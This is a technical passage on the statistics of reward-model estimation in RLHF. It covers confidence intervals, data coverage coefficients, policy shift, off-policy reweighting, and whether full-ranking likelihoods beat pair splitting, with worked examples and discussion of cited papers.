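The Fisher information of a comparison is the expected curvature of its negative log-likelihood. For a feature difference x it equals σ′(θ*·x) x xᵀ, and the average over the dataset is

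H = (1/n) Σ_i σ′(θ*·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

H is the data covariance with each comparison weighted by the slope of the logistic function at its true reward gap.

The large-sample covariance follows from an expansion of the gradient. If the estimate lies strictly inside the limit B, the gradient of the average loss is zero there. Expanding it around θ* gives

0 ≈ g + H(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹g,

where g = −(1/n) Σ_i V_i x_i is the gradient at θ*, as in the proof of Lemma 3.1. If p_i is the probability of choosing the first response, the variance of V_i is p_i(1 − p_i), which is exactly σ′(θ*·x_i). The covariance of g is therefore H/n, and

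Cov(θ̂) ≈ H⁻¹(H/n)H⁻¹ = H⁻¹/n.

By the central limit theorem, θ̂ is also approximately normal. The expected squared error in the data norm is tr(Σ_D H⁻¹)/n. If every comparison has curvature γ, then H = γΣ_D and the squared error is d/(γn). If the reward gaps vary across comparisons, the squared error lies between 4d/n and d/(γn).

The square of the bound in Lemma 3.1 is of order d/(γ²n), which has one factor of 1/γ too many. A lopsided comparison has a flat likelihood, but its label is almost certain and so adds little noise. At a reward gap of 6, the variance of the label is 0.0025. The extra factor appears because the proof uses the weak curvature but replaces this variance with 1.

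Choosing a better sub-Gaussian parameter s recovers only part of the loss. At a gap of 4 the variance is 0.018, but the smallest valid s² is about 0.12, because the rare upset produces a large V_i. Recovering the rest requires an inequality that uses the variance itself, such as Bernstein's.

In the earlier example with d = 4,096 and n = 100,000, near-even choices have curvature 1/4 and give an error of √(4 × 4,096/100,000) ≈ 0.40. If every comparison has curvature 0.105, the error is 0.62, while the lemma's bound is 1.9. The table covers other gaps.

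| Reward gap | γ | Lemma 3.1 with C = 1 | Large-sample error if every pair has this gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.9 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 82 | 4.1 |

Reaching an error of 0.5 would require about 66,000 near-even comparisons, or 156,000 at a gap of 2, whereas the lemma requires 1.5 million.

These figures assume that the limit on the length of θ doesn't affect the fit, but it would with L = B = 1, as in the original example. The eigenvalues of Σ_D then sum to at most 4, and an unrestricted fit to 100,000 near-even choices would have a parameter error with a root-mean-square length of at least 13. If the true and estimated θ both satisfy the limit, the error can't be longer than 2. An estimator that uses this limit can therefore have a smaller error than the large-sample formula predicts, by an amount that depends on the eigenvalues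 of Σ_D.

### How many comparisons the sharper rate needs

The large-sample formula doesn't specify how large n must be. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) gives a sufficient size for Gaussian feature differences, rescaled so that their covariance is the identity. Let R be the larger of e ≈ 2.7 and the length of θ* after this rescaling. If n is at least a constant times R(d + t), then with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) the estimate exists and its excess risk is at most a constant times (d + t)/n. Excess risk is the increase in expected log-loss on a new comparison when θ̂ is used instead of θ*. Close to θ*, it is about half the squared error weighted by H, so the bound matches the large-sample rate up to a constant.

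Gaussian differences can produce arbitrarily large reward gaps, so γ would be zero and Lemma 3.1 would give no bound. The actual error grows only as a power of R. The error is of order √(R³(d + t)/n) in the length of θ̂ and √((d + t)/(Rn)) in its direction. It stays this small because about 1/R of the comparisons still have gaps below 1, and those supply most of the information.

The required sample size is also close to the minimum. If n is below a smaller constant times R(d + t), the maximum-likelihood estimate fails to exist with probability at least e^(−t). Chardon and colleagues extend the guarantee to other distributions, with additional factors of log⁴R. The extension mainly requires that enough pairs have small reward gaps while still differing in every other direction.

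Earlier results required much larger samples. *Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (2018) covers logistic regression among other methods, and its result requires a sample of order ρd² when the model is correct, where ρ depends on the curvature at θ*. For 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million. Under stronger assumptions on the features, the required sample size becomes nearly linear in d. Even then, Chardon and colleagues calculate that with Gaussian features n would have to grow as R⁸d, and the risk bound would have an extra factor of R³.

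For pairs fixed in advance, with no assumption about how the features are distributed, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, bound the error in a single reward difference. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|x·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ 3.5 √(xᵀ(nH)⁻¹x) √(log(2(2 + m)/δ)),

where m is the number of distinct feature differences in the dataset. The first square root is the large-sample standard error, and no separate factor of 1/γ appears. Their proof uses Bernstein's inequality to bring in the actual variance of the labels.

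The theorem applies only if x_iᵀ(nH)⁻¹x_i is at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)) for every collected pair. The sum of these quantities, weighted by the slopes σ′(θ*·x_i), is d, so the number of comparisons n must exceed 4d² even when every choice is close to 50/50. That means at least 67 million comparisons with 4,096 features, though about 13,000 could be enough with 50 features. Jun and colleagues leave open how far this condition can be relaxed.

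### A confidence interval for one reward difference

To compute an interval for the reward difference between two responses, a developer replaces θ* with θ̂ in the information matrix:

J = Σ_i σ′(θ̂·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The approximate 95% interval for a feature difference x is

θ̂·x ± 1.96 √(xᵀJ⁻¹x).

Suppose 100 annotators label each of the four pairs in the first section's table and the fit returns the true weights, θ̂ = (1, 0.5). The four estimated gaps are 2, 1, −1 and 1.5, with slopes 0.105, 0.197, 0.197 and 0.149. Adding the terms gives 96.2 for the correct-claims entry of J and 14.9 for each of the other three.

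For a pair that differs by two correct claims, x = (2, 0), the estimated reward difference is 2, with a standard error of 0.22 and an interval from 1.57 to 2.43. For the choice between (3, 0) and (1, 3), where x = (2, −3), the estimate is 0.5, but the standard error is 0.95 and the interval runs from −1.37 to 2.37. The first response could therefore win anywhere from 20% to 91% of the time. The 400 labels are not enough to tell which response is better, because only one of the four pairs varied the number of worked examples. Excluding zero from the interval would take about 5,600 labels on the same pairs.

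The multiplier 1.96 relies on the normal approximation. Jun and colleagues give a finite-sample version that uses J, with the constant 5.2 in place of 3.5. Their condition holds in this example, and the multiplier becomes 12.2, so the guaranteed interval is about six times as wide as the approximate one.

Either interval covers one pair chosen in advance, but a greedy policy tends to pick responses whose rewards the model overestimates. A large-sample interval that holds for all feature differences at once needs a multiplier of 2.45 with two features and about 65 with 4,096.

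The normal approximation also becomes unreliable when the number of features is a substantial fraction of the number of comparisons, as with 8,192 features and 33,000 comparisons. *A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) reports that the usual finite-sample corrections do not give valid p-values in this case.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) relax the assumption that all annotators are equally consistent in choosing the better response. They estimate the rewards and the annotators' consistency together, which makes the problem non-convex, and derive confidence intervals for the rewards. They use these intervals to test whether one response has a higher reward than another and to account for uncertainty in best-of-N selection.

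Lu, Lee and colleagues (2025) study comparisons that depend on earlier answers in *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback*. Their algorithm sometimes chooses at random in a first stage, then relies on its estimates in a second. They prove that the estimates are asymptotically normal despite the dependent samples, and use the method to rank language models on medical anatomy questions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, how to make valid inferences remains largely an open problem when developers collect comparisons adaptively, prompts are unevenly distributed and annotators differ.

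## Which reward differences does the data fail to pin down?

If the error is small in the data norm, the estimated reward differences are accurate on average over the pairs that annotators compared. Policy training also relies on reward differences for other pairs. For a pair with feature difference z, the error in the reward difference is at most the data-norm error multiplied by a factor that depends only on z and Σ_D. This factor measures how well the comparisons cover z, and a developer can compute it before anyone labels a pair.

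### From the data norm to one reward difference

Let Δ = θ̂ − θ* and suppose that Σ_D has an inverse. Then z·Δ is the inner product of Σ_D^(−1/2)z and Σ_D^(1/2)Δ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|z·Δ| ≤ ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} ‖Δ‖_Σ, where ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} = √(zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z).

The factor ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹} is the coverage coefficient of z, and a large coefficient means poor coverage. No smaller factor would make the bound hold for every error Δ, because the two sides are equal when Δ is proportional to Σ_D⁻¹z.

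Suppose 99% of comparisons have the feature difference (1, 0) and 1% have (0, 1). Then Σ_D is diagonal with entries 0.99 and 0.01. The coefficient of (1, 0) is 1/√0.99 ≈ 1.005, and that of (0, 1) is 1/√0.01 = 10. A data-norm error of 0.1 therefore permits an error of up to 0.10 in the first weight and 1.0 in the second. For a comparison with feature difference (0, 1), an error of 1.0 in the second weight can change the estimated preference probability from 50% to 73%. If the comparisons were split evenly between the two features, both coefficients would be √2, and the same data-norm error would permit an error of at most 0.14 in either weight.

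For the four comparisons in the first section's table, the choice between (3, 0) and (1, 3) has z = (2, −3) and a coefficient of 7.3. The estimate (1.2, 1.5) had a data-norm error of 0.65, so the inequality allows an error of up to 4.7 in this reward difference. The actual error was 2.6.

With many features, the inequality gives a very loose bound for any single pair. Even for the pairs in the dataset, the squared coefficients always average tr(Σ_D⁻¹Σ_D) = d, so with 4,096 features the root-mean-square coefficient is 64. The bound covers the worst case, where the whole error points in the direction of z. This is unlikely for a pair chosen in advance, and the large-sample standard error from the previous section is smaller by a factor of about √d. But the inequality holds for all pairs at once, including those that a policy selects because their rewards are wrong.

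### Three ways to state coverage

The strongest condition is a lower limit on λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D. It bounds the coefficient of every z by |z|/√λ_min. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning policies from fixed datasets, calls this kind of condition "feature coverage". A weaker condition limits the largest coefficient over a set Z of differences that a policy might face. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) uses a version that takes the worst case over a set of policies, each represented by its average feature vector. The weakest limits the coefficient of one target difference, such as the difference between the average features of the best policy and those of a reference.

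The table applies all three to the 99-to-1 dataset. The set Z contains (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the target is (1, 0).

| Measure | Value | When it is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√λ_min | 10 | The comparisons miss some direction of feature space, even one in which no two responses differ |
| Largest coefficient over Z | 6.1 | Some difference in Z has a component in a missed direction |
| Coefficient of the target | 1.0 | The target itself has a component in a missed direction |

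The eigenvalue condition is hard to satisfy with thousands of features. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the eigenvalues of Σ_D sum to at most 4, so λ_min is at most 4/d. With 4,096 features, 1/√λ_min is then at least 32. If a set Z includes all the collected pairs, its largest coefficient is at least √d = 64. But the coefficient of a single target can be 1 with any number of features, for example if annotators compare only that pair.

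*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) extends the single-target measure to rewards that need not be linear. Its coefficient is the largest ratio, over all rewards in the model class, of the average error on the target to the root-mean-square error on the data. For linear rewards, this coefficient is at most ‖z‖_{Σ⁻¹}. The two are equal if θ* is strictly shorter than the limit B, because the ratio doesn't depend on the length of Δ.

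If the class contains every possible reward function, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of a density ratio. That ratio is the largest factor by which any response is more likely under the target policy than under the policy that supplied the data. It can be enormous for long responses. If the target policy makes each of 200 tokens 1.1 times as likely, the whole response is about 190 million times as likely. A linear reward avoids this problem because a response that never appears in the dataset can still have features that the data covers well.

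Zhan and colleagues also show that some coverage requirement of this kind is unavoidable. They consider annotators who compare whole trajectories. For any method and any number of comparisons, there is a problem where the density ratio at each step is at most 2 but the learned policy's expected suboptimality exceeds a fixed constant. This holds even if a trajectory's reward is the sum of its single-step rewards, so the data must cover the target's whole trajectories, not just their individual steps.

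### The null space and the reference vector

The null space of Σ_D consists of the directions that the comparisons don't cover at all. If z has a component in this null space, the coefficient for z is infinite. Replacing Σ_D with Σ_D + λI makes the coefficient finite, but it grows like 1/√λ as λ shrinks.

Sometimes the coefficient is infinite only because the calculation uses the features of one response where it should use a difference. The earlier example from Zhu and colleagues has one prompt and two responses, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Every comparison has the difference (0, 1) or its negative, so Σ_D has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. The squared coefficient of the first response's own features, (1, 1), is

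1/λ + 1/(1 + λ),

which has no limit as λ goes to zero. At λ = 0.01, the coefficient is already 10. Now subtract the reference vector v = (1, 0) from both responses' features. The first response becomes (0, 1), with a coefficient of 1/√(1 + λ), which is at most 1.

Subtracting v lowers every response's reward by the same amount, θ·v, so it cannot change which response a policy prefers.

Zhu and colleagues recommend taking v to be the most common feature vector in the data. This works with one prompt but can fail with several. Suppose that the first feature depends only on the prompt and equals 1 for half the prompts and 3 for the other half. Every policy's average feature vector then has a 2 in the first entry. If v comes from a single response, a 1 or −1 is left over in that entry, and the coefficient is still infinite. Zhan and colleagues subtract the average reward under a reference distribution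 of responses, preferably the distribution that supplied one side of each comparison. If both averages cover the same prompts, the first entry cancels exactly. (If the target policy is itself the reference, the coefficient is zero.)

No choice of v helps when the decision depends on a missed direction. For example, the difference between (3, 0) and (1, 3) is (2, −3) whatever v is, so the reward difference depends on the weight on worked examples, which is unknown after only the first three comparisons in the first section's table. This cannot happen in the previous section's graph problems if the graph is connected, because the only missed direction raises every item's weight equally.

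### Sample and population covariance

Σ_D describes the comparisons a developer has collected. The population covariance, Σ_P = E[x xᵀ], averages over all the comparisons the same source of prompts and responses could produce. Lemma 3.1 bounds the error under Σ_D, but the average squared error on new pairs from that source is ΔᵀΣ_PΔ. A developer planning a dataset also has to reason about Σ_P, because Σ_D does not exist yet.

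Σ_D and Σ_P can differ greatly in rare directions. If a source produces the difference (0, 1) in 1% of comparisons, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of not containing it. In that case, the coefficient of (0, 1) is infinite under Σ_D but 10 under Σ_P.

Let K be the largest value of xᵀΣ_P⁻¹x over all pairs that the source could produce. For c between 0 and 1, the matrix Chernoff inequality, one of the main tools in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015), implies that with probability at least 1 − δ

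(1 − c) vᵀΣ_Pv ≤ vᵀΣ_Dv ≤ (1 + c) vᵀΣ_Pv for every v, if n ≥ 3K log(2d/δ)/c².

With c = ½, each coefficient under Σ_D is at most √2 times its value under Σ_P. K is the squared coverage coefficient of the worst-covered pair in the population. In the two-feature example, K is 100, so for δ = 0.05 the condition requires about 5,300 comparisons, about 53 of which would be of the rare kind.

Since xᵀΣ_P⁻¹x averages d, K is at least d, and n has to be at least of order d log d. For 4,096 features, the condition requires at least 590,000 comparisons. About 300,000 are enough if the feature differences are Gaussian, by the condition n ≥ 18.27(d + log(1/δ))/c² in *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025). When K is unknown, a developer can replace it with the largest squared length of x divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_P, a ratio that appears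 in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026). This ratio is never smaller than K and can be far larger.

A bound on the absolute gap between the matrices would be much less useful here, because it can be far larger than the average eigenvalue of Σ_P. *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025) bounds the largest eigenvalue of the gap, in absolute value, by a constant times R²√(log(d/δ)/n), where R is the greatest length of x. With R = 2, 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and a constant of 1, this bound is 0.04, while the eigenvalues of Σ_P average at most 0.001. If Σ_P has no inverse, the comparison still works for Σ_P + λI. *Stabilizing Q-learning with Linear Architectures for Provably Efficient Learning* (2022) proves a version for λ at least of order R² log(d/δ)/n, with no condition on the smallest eigenvalue.

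### When the policy moves away from the compared responses

The compared responses usually come from the initial policy. As training changes the policy, the reward model is applied to pairs unlike those in the dataset. Let Σ_new be the average of x xᵀ over pairs from the new policy, and let C be the smallest number for which vᵀΣ_newv ≤ C vᵀΣ_Dv for every v. The root-mean-square error on the new pairs is then at most √C times the data-norm error. If half of the new policy's pairs differ in the first feature and the other half differ in the second, the 99-to-1 dataset gives C = 0.5/0.01 = 50, so a data-norm error of 0.1 can become an error of 0.71 on the new pairs.

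Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, define C in the same way, but use the covariance of single responses' features under each policy. (For two independent responses to one prompt, x has twice that covariance, so C is unchanged.) They bound C by the largest density ratio between the policies. For log-linear policies with feature vectors of length at most 1, they also bound it by exp(2r), where r is the distance between the two policies' parameter vectors. At r = 2 this second bound is about 55, though C may be much smaller.

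They also prove a lower bound for methods that use only comparisons from the initial policy. In their construction, the initial policy nearly always produces the same response, while the target policy chooses almost evenly among d responses. The sum of the absolute errors in the d weights is then at least of order d√(C/n) for any such method, where C is the worst coverage over a neighbourhood of the target.

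C covers only pairs in which both responses come from the new policy. A policy that always gives the same response to a given prompt has x = 0 for every pair, so C = 0 however unusual that response is. To compare the new policy with the old one, a developer needs the coefficient of the difference between their average features.

Under the assumptions used so far, moving the policy makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the same θ* is correct for every pair. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, in this case, no method improves on maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. The excess log-loss on the new pairs is of order tr(H_new H⁻¹)/n, up to logarithmic factors, where H_new is the average Fisher information of those pairs. For near-even choices in the example above, the trace is 50.5, compared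 with 2 if the policy had not moved, so the same accuracy takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

If the true reward is not linear, the shift can also cause an error that more labels do not reduce. Suppose the only feature f is the length of a response in hundreds of words, and the true reward is 4f − f², which rises up to 200 words and then falls. If annotators compare only 100-word responses with empty ones, the true gap is 3, and the weight in a linear reward model converges to 3. The model then predicts that a 400-word response is better than a 300-word one by 3, when it is worse by 3.

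### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to correct this second kind of error without new labels. They assume that no reward in the model class matches human preferences exactly, so the best fit depends on which responses the policy produces. Their method refits the reward to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. If π¹ is the initial policy and πⁱ the current one, the weight of a pair of responses a and b is

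w = πⁱ(a|s) πⁱ(b|s) / ( π¹(a|s) π¹(b|s) ).

The annotators' choice probabilities do not appear because they do not depend on which policy wrote the responses. If a few pairs in the length example had compared a 400-word response with a 300-word one, those pairs would have large weights under a policy that writes long responses, and the fitted slope could turn negative.

Suppose that no weight exceeds W and no single comparison's log-loss exceeds C_l. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's expected log-loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the lowest in the model class by at most

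4W·R_n + W·C_l √(2 log(2/δ)/n).

R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward class can fit random labels. For linear rewards it is at most 2LB/√n. With L = B = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.044W. A reward that is zero everywhere has a log-loss of 0.69, so the bound is uninformative once W exceeds about 16. Weights this large are easy to reach. If both responses have 50 tokens and the current policy makes each token 3% more likely, the weight is 19.

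Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward network of four hidden units. Refitting with the full weights made the reward accurate near the current policy again, and the policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while standard RLHF stalled. They then trained language models on about 278,000 pairs labeled by a large reward model instead of human annotators. The reward model always picked the response it scored higher, so the labels did not follow the Bradley–Terry model. The table gives the share of responses that the reward model preferred to a reference response. The uncorrected runs used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, except those with the largest model, which used a variant called GRPO.

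| Model and task | Uncorrected | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and each of the others uses one. With GPT-4.1 Nano as both annotator and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% after three stages.

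These gains are weak evidence that the weighting itself helps. To limit variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in the language-model runs, so even a pair that had become a million times as likely counted at most 1.4% more. They also changed the KL penalty at each stage to keep the policy close to its most recent version instead of the initial model. In a single-seed comparison, uncorrected training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full two-stage method 68.6%. The final 1.1-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds in the main experiment.

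Reweighting the comparisons also cannot fill gaps in coverage. Language models give every response some positive probability, so the weights are always defined, but a finite dataset contains only certain feature differences. Multiplying the terms x_i x_iᵀ by positive weights changes the eigenvalues of Σ_D but not its null space. To learn about a direction in that null space, a developer needs new comparisons between responses that differ along it.

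## Are full rankings better than the pairs they contain?

An annotator can rank several responses to a prompt instead of choosing between two. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine contains 36. A developer can fit the reward model to whole rankings or to the separate pairs. If annotators rank as the Plackett–Luce model describes, fitting whole rankings is slightly more accurate in large samples. When all the responses have equal rewards, the variance of the estimate is 4% lower than with pairs for rankings of three, and 12.5% lower for rankings of nine. The number of responses in each ranking affects accuracy far more than the choice between the two fits.

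### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(reward). If r_1, …, r_K are the rewards in ranked order, best first, the probability of the ranking is

P = ∏_{j=1}^{K−1} exp(r_j) / (exp(r_j) + exp(r_{j+1}) + … + exp(r_K)).

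With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model.

If three responses a, b and c have exp(reward) equal to 4, 1 and 1, the reward of a is higher than each of the others by log 4 ≈ 1.39. The annotator ranks a first with probability 4/6 and then ranks b and c in either order with probability 1/2, so the orders a, b, c and a, c, b each have probability 1/3. The two orders with a in the middle have probability 2/15 each, and the two with a last have probability 1/30 each.

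*Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) describes the model in a second, equivalent way. Each response's score is its reward plus independent Gumbel noise, and the annotator sorts the responses by score. The difference between two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so response a beats response b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), whatever other responses are in the ranking.

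### Two ways to fit a ranking

Zhu and colleagues analyse two estimators. The full-likelihood estimate maximizes the sum of log P over the n rankings in the dataset. Pair splitting treats every pair in a ranking as a separate Bradley–Terry comparison and maximizes

Σ_i Σ_{j<k} log σ(θ·x_i,jk),

where x_i,jk is the feature vector of the response in place j of ranking i minus that of the response in place k. OpenAI used pair splitting for InstructGPT. The technique is older than RLHF and also goes by the name "rank-breaking". Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, cite Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2013) and Khetan and Oh (2016), who worked on combining many rankings into one.

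Both log-likelihoods are concave in θ, so neither is hard to maximize, but each pick contributes differently to their gradients. In the full likelihood, the annotator's first pick contributes the chosen response's features minus a weighted average of the features of all K responses. When the ranking is split into pairs, the same pick counts as K − 1 separate wins, one over each of the other responses.

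### Why splitting is consistent, and when it fails

Pair splitting ignores the dependence between pairs that share a response. If responses a, b and c have equal rewards, a beats c half the time. But if a beats b, its noisy score is probably high, and its chance of beating c rises to 2/3. Pairs with no response in common are independent because their outcomes depend on different noise variables. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this property to extract several independent comparisons from one ranking.

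The dependence does not bias the estimate. At the true parameter, the expected gradient of the split log-likelihood is a sum over pairs, and each term is x times the difference between the pair's actual win probability and σ(θ*·x). Under the Plackett–Luce model, every such difference is zero, so the expected gradient is zero. Dependence between pairs doesn't change this, because expectation is linear. The split estimate therefore converges to θ* as the number of independent rankings grows, provided the pairs span all directions of feature space.

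This argument requires that whether a pair is used in the fit does not depend on which of its two responses won. That holds if the developer uses every pair. It also holds if annotators rank only the best m responses and the developer uses every pair with at least one of those m, because no matter when the annotator first picks one of a and b, the pick is a with probability σ(r_a − r_b).

Other selections fail, as the table shows for the example with strengths 4, 1 and 1, assuming each response has its own weight and the number of rankings is unlimited. The true lead of a over b is 1.39.

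| Pairs taken from each ranking | Estimated lead of a over b |
|---|---|
| All three pairs | 1.39 |
| The best response against each of the others | 1.39 |
| Each response against the one directly below it | 1.03 |
| Each of the others against the worst response | 1.95 |
| The best response against the worst | 2.30 |

Keeping only the best and the worst response exaggerates a's lead over b, because a rarely finishes last. In such pairs, a beats b ten times for every loss, while the true ratio is four to one. Comparing only neighbours understates the lead, because it leaves out the rankings in which a finishes first and b last. Collecting more rankings does not reduce either error. Rescaling could correct the estimate in this example, but in general the distortion also depends on the other responses in the ranking, so no single factor corrects every pair.

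For partial rankings of these kinds, a developer can instead maximize the probability of exactly what the annotator reported. If annotators report only the worst response, that probability is the sum of the probabilities of all full rankings that put that response last.

### The finite-sample bounds

Zhu and colleagues bound the error of both estimators in the data norm. The data covariance Σ_D now averages x xᵀ over all nK(K−1)/2 pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the full-likelihood estimate satisfies (Theorem 4.1)

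‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ C √( K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = exp(−4LB),

and the split estimate satisfies (Theorem 4.2)

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ_D+λI} ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB² ), with γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)).

With L = B = 1, equal constants and a negligible λ, the bound for the full likelihood is about 92 times the split bound for K = 4 and about 460 times for K = 9. Most of the difference comes from the factor K⁴ inside the root, and the rest from the smaller γ.

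These are upper bounds, and a larger upper bound does not imply a larger error. Zhu and colleagues call the dependence on K "likely to be loose". The proof compares an upper limit on the gradient noise with a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. For the split estimator, both limits grow with the number of pairs per ranking, so K cancels. For the full likelihood, the noise limit grows as K² but the curvature limit stays at γ, although the true curvature also grows with K. At equal rewards, the curvature per ranking is (K − H_K)/2 times Σ_D, where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. The factor (K − H_K)/2 is 0.96 for K = 4 and 3.1 for K = 9. The covariance of the gradient noise in one ranking is the same matrix, so the squared error is about 2d/((K − H_K)n), which falls as K rises.

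The published proofs of both theorems also contain a step that fails for large n. They stack the noise from every pair into one vector V and bound its squared length by a quantity that doesn't depend on n. But V has one entry for every pair in the dataset, and at equal rewards its squared length in the split case equals nK(K−1)/8. Keeping the matrix M between the two copies of V, as in the proof of Lemma 3.1, fixes this step and proves both theorems with the stated rates.

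The split bound is also loose in K, since it is the same for a ranking of nine responses as for a single pair. Disjoint pairs are independent, so using only those pairs gives a tighter bound. Before seeing the rankings, a developer can divide each set of K responses into ⌊K/2⌋ pairs with no response in common and discard all other pairs. Lemma 3.1 then applies directly to the remaining n⌊K/2⌋ comparisons. For K = 9, this halves the bound compared with one pair per prompt. But it uses only four of the 36 pairs, so neither theorem's bound can be close to the actual error of an estimator that uses all 36.

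### The large-sample variance

In large samples both estimates are approximately normal around θ*. Let F be the Fisher information in one ranking, S the expected curvature of one ranking's split loss, and G the gradient of its split log-likelihood at θ*. Theorem 4.3 of Zhu and colleagues gives the variances

Cov(full likelihood) ≈ F⁻¹/n and Cov(split) ≈ S⁻¹ Cov(G) S⁻¹/n.

The first variance is never larger than the second. The expected value of G is zero at every possible true parameter, and differentiating this identity shows that the covariance between G and the gradient of the full log-likelihood is S. To first order, the split estimate's error therefore equals the full-likelihood estimate's error plus extra noise uncorrelated with it.

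The formula for F in the published theorem appears to be twice as large as it should be. It sums over ordered pairs, which counts every pair twice, and lacks the factor of ½ that corrects for this in the appendix's Hessian. For K = 2, the two estimators are identical, but the printed formula gives the full-likelihood estimate half the variance of the split one. The calculation below therefore uses an F derived from the covariance of the features at each pick.

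### How much the full likelihood gains at equal rewards

The variances have simple forms when all K responses have equal rewards. Let Q be the sum of x xᵀ over the K(K−1)/2 pairs in the set.

Start with the full likelihood. When m responses remain, the annotator picks each with probability 1/m. The information in this pick is the covariance matrix of the features of a randomly chosen remaining response, which equals 1/m² times the sum of x xᵀ over the remaining pairs. Any given pair is still there with probability m(m−1)/(K(K−1)). The expected information in the pick is therefore (1 − 1/m)Q/(K(K−1)), and adding up the picks from m = K down to m = 2 gives

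F = (K − H_K) Q / (K(K−1)).

For the split estimate, every comparison is even and has curvature 1/4, so S = Q/4. In the gradient G, the features of each response have a weight equal to half its number of wins minus half its number of losses. That is (K+1)/2 minus the response's rank. At equal rewards all rankings are equally likely, so each rank has variance (K² − 1)/12 and any two ranks have covariance −(K+1)/12. These combine to

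Cov(G) = (K+1) Q/12, so S⁻¹ Cov(G) S⁻¹ = (4(K+1)/3) Q⁻¹.

Dividing the full-likelihood variance by the split variance cancels Q:

F⁻¹ / (S⁻¹ Cov(G) S⁻¹) = 3K(K−1) / (4(K+1)(K − H_K)).

This ratio is the same in every direction and for every feature map. It falls towards 0.75 as K grows, so at equal rewards the full likelihood never lowers the variance by more than a quarter.

A single pair drawn at random from the same set has expected information Q/(2K(K−1)). Comparing this with F shows that one ranking is worth 2(K − H_K) random pairs under the full likelihood and 3K(K−1)/(2(K+1)) random pairs under the split estimate.

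| K | Pairs in the ranking | Worth in random pairs, full likelihood | Worth in random pairs, split | Full-likelihood variance ÷ split variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 0.964 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.83 | 3.60 | 0.939 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 0.875 |

For large K, a ranking is worth about 2K random pairs under the full likelihood and 1.5K under splitting, even though it contains about K²/2 pairs. Rankings can still save annotators time, because ranking nine responses means reading nine, while comparing 12 pairs from separate prompts means reading 24.

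InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings contained between 198,000 pairs (if each ranked four responses) and 1.2 million (if each ranked nine). If all responses had equal rewards, splitting the rankings into pairs would yield as much information as 119,000 to 356,000 independent random pairs. Using the full likelihood would raise this range to 127,000 to 407,000.

Unequal rewards change the ratio. Suppose three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the true weight is 2. Neighbouring responses then differ in reward by 2, and the same formulas give a ratio of 0.953 instead of 0.964.

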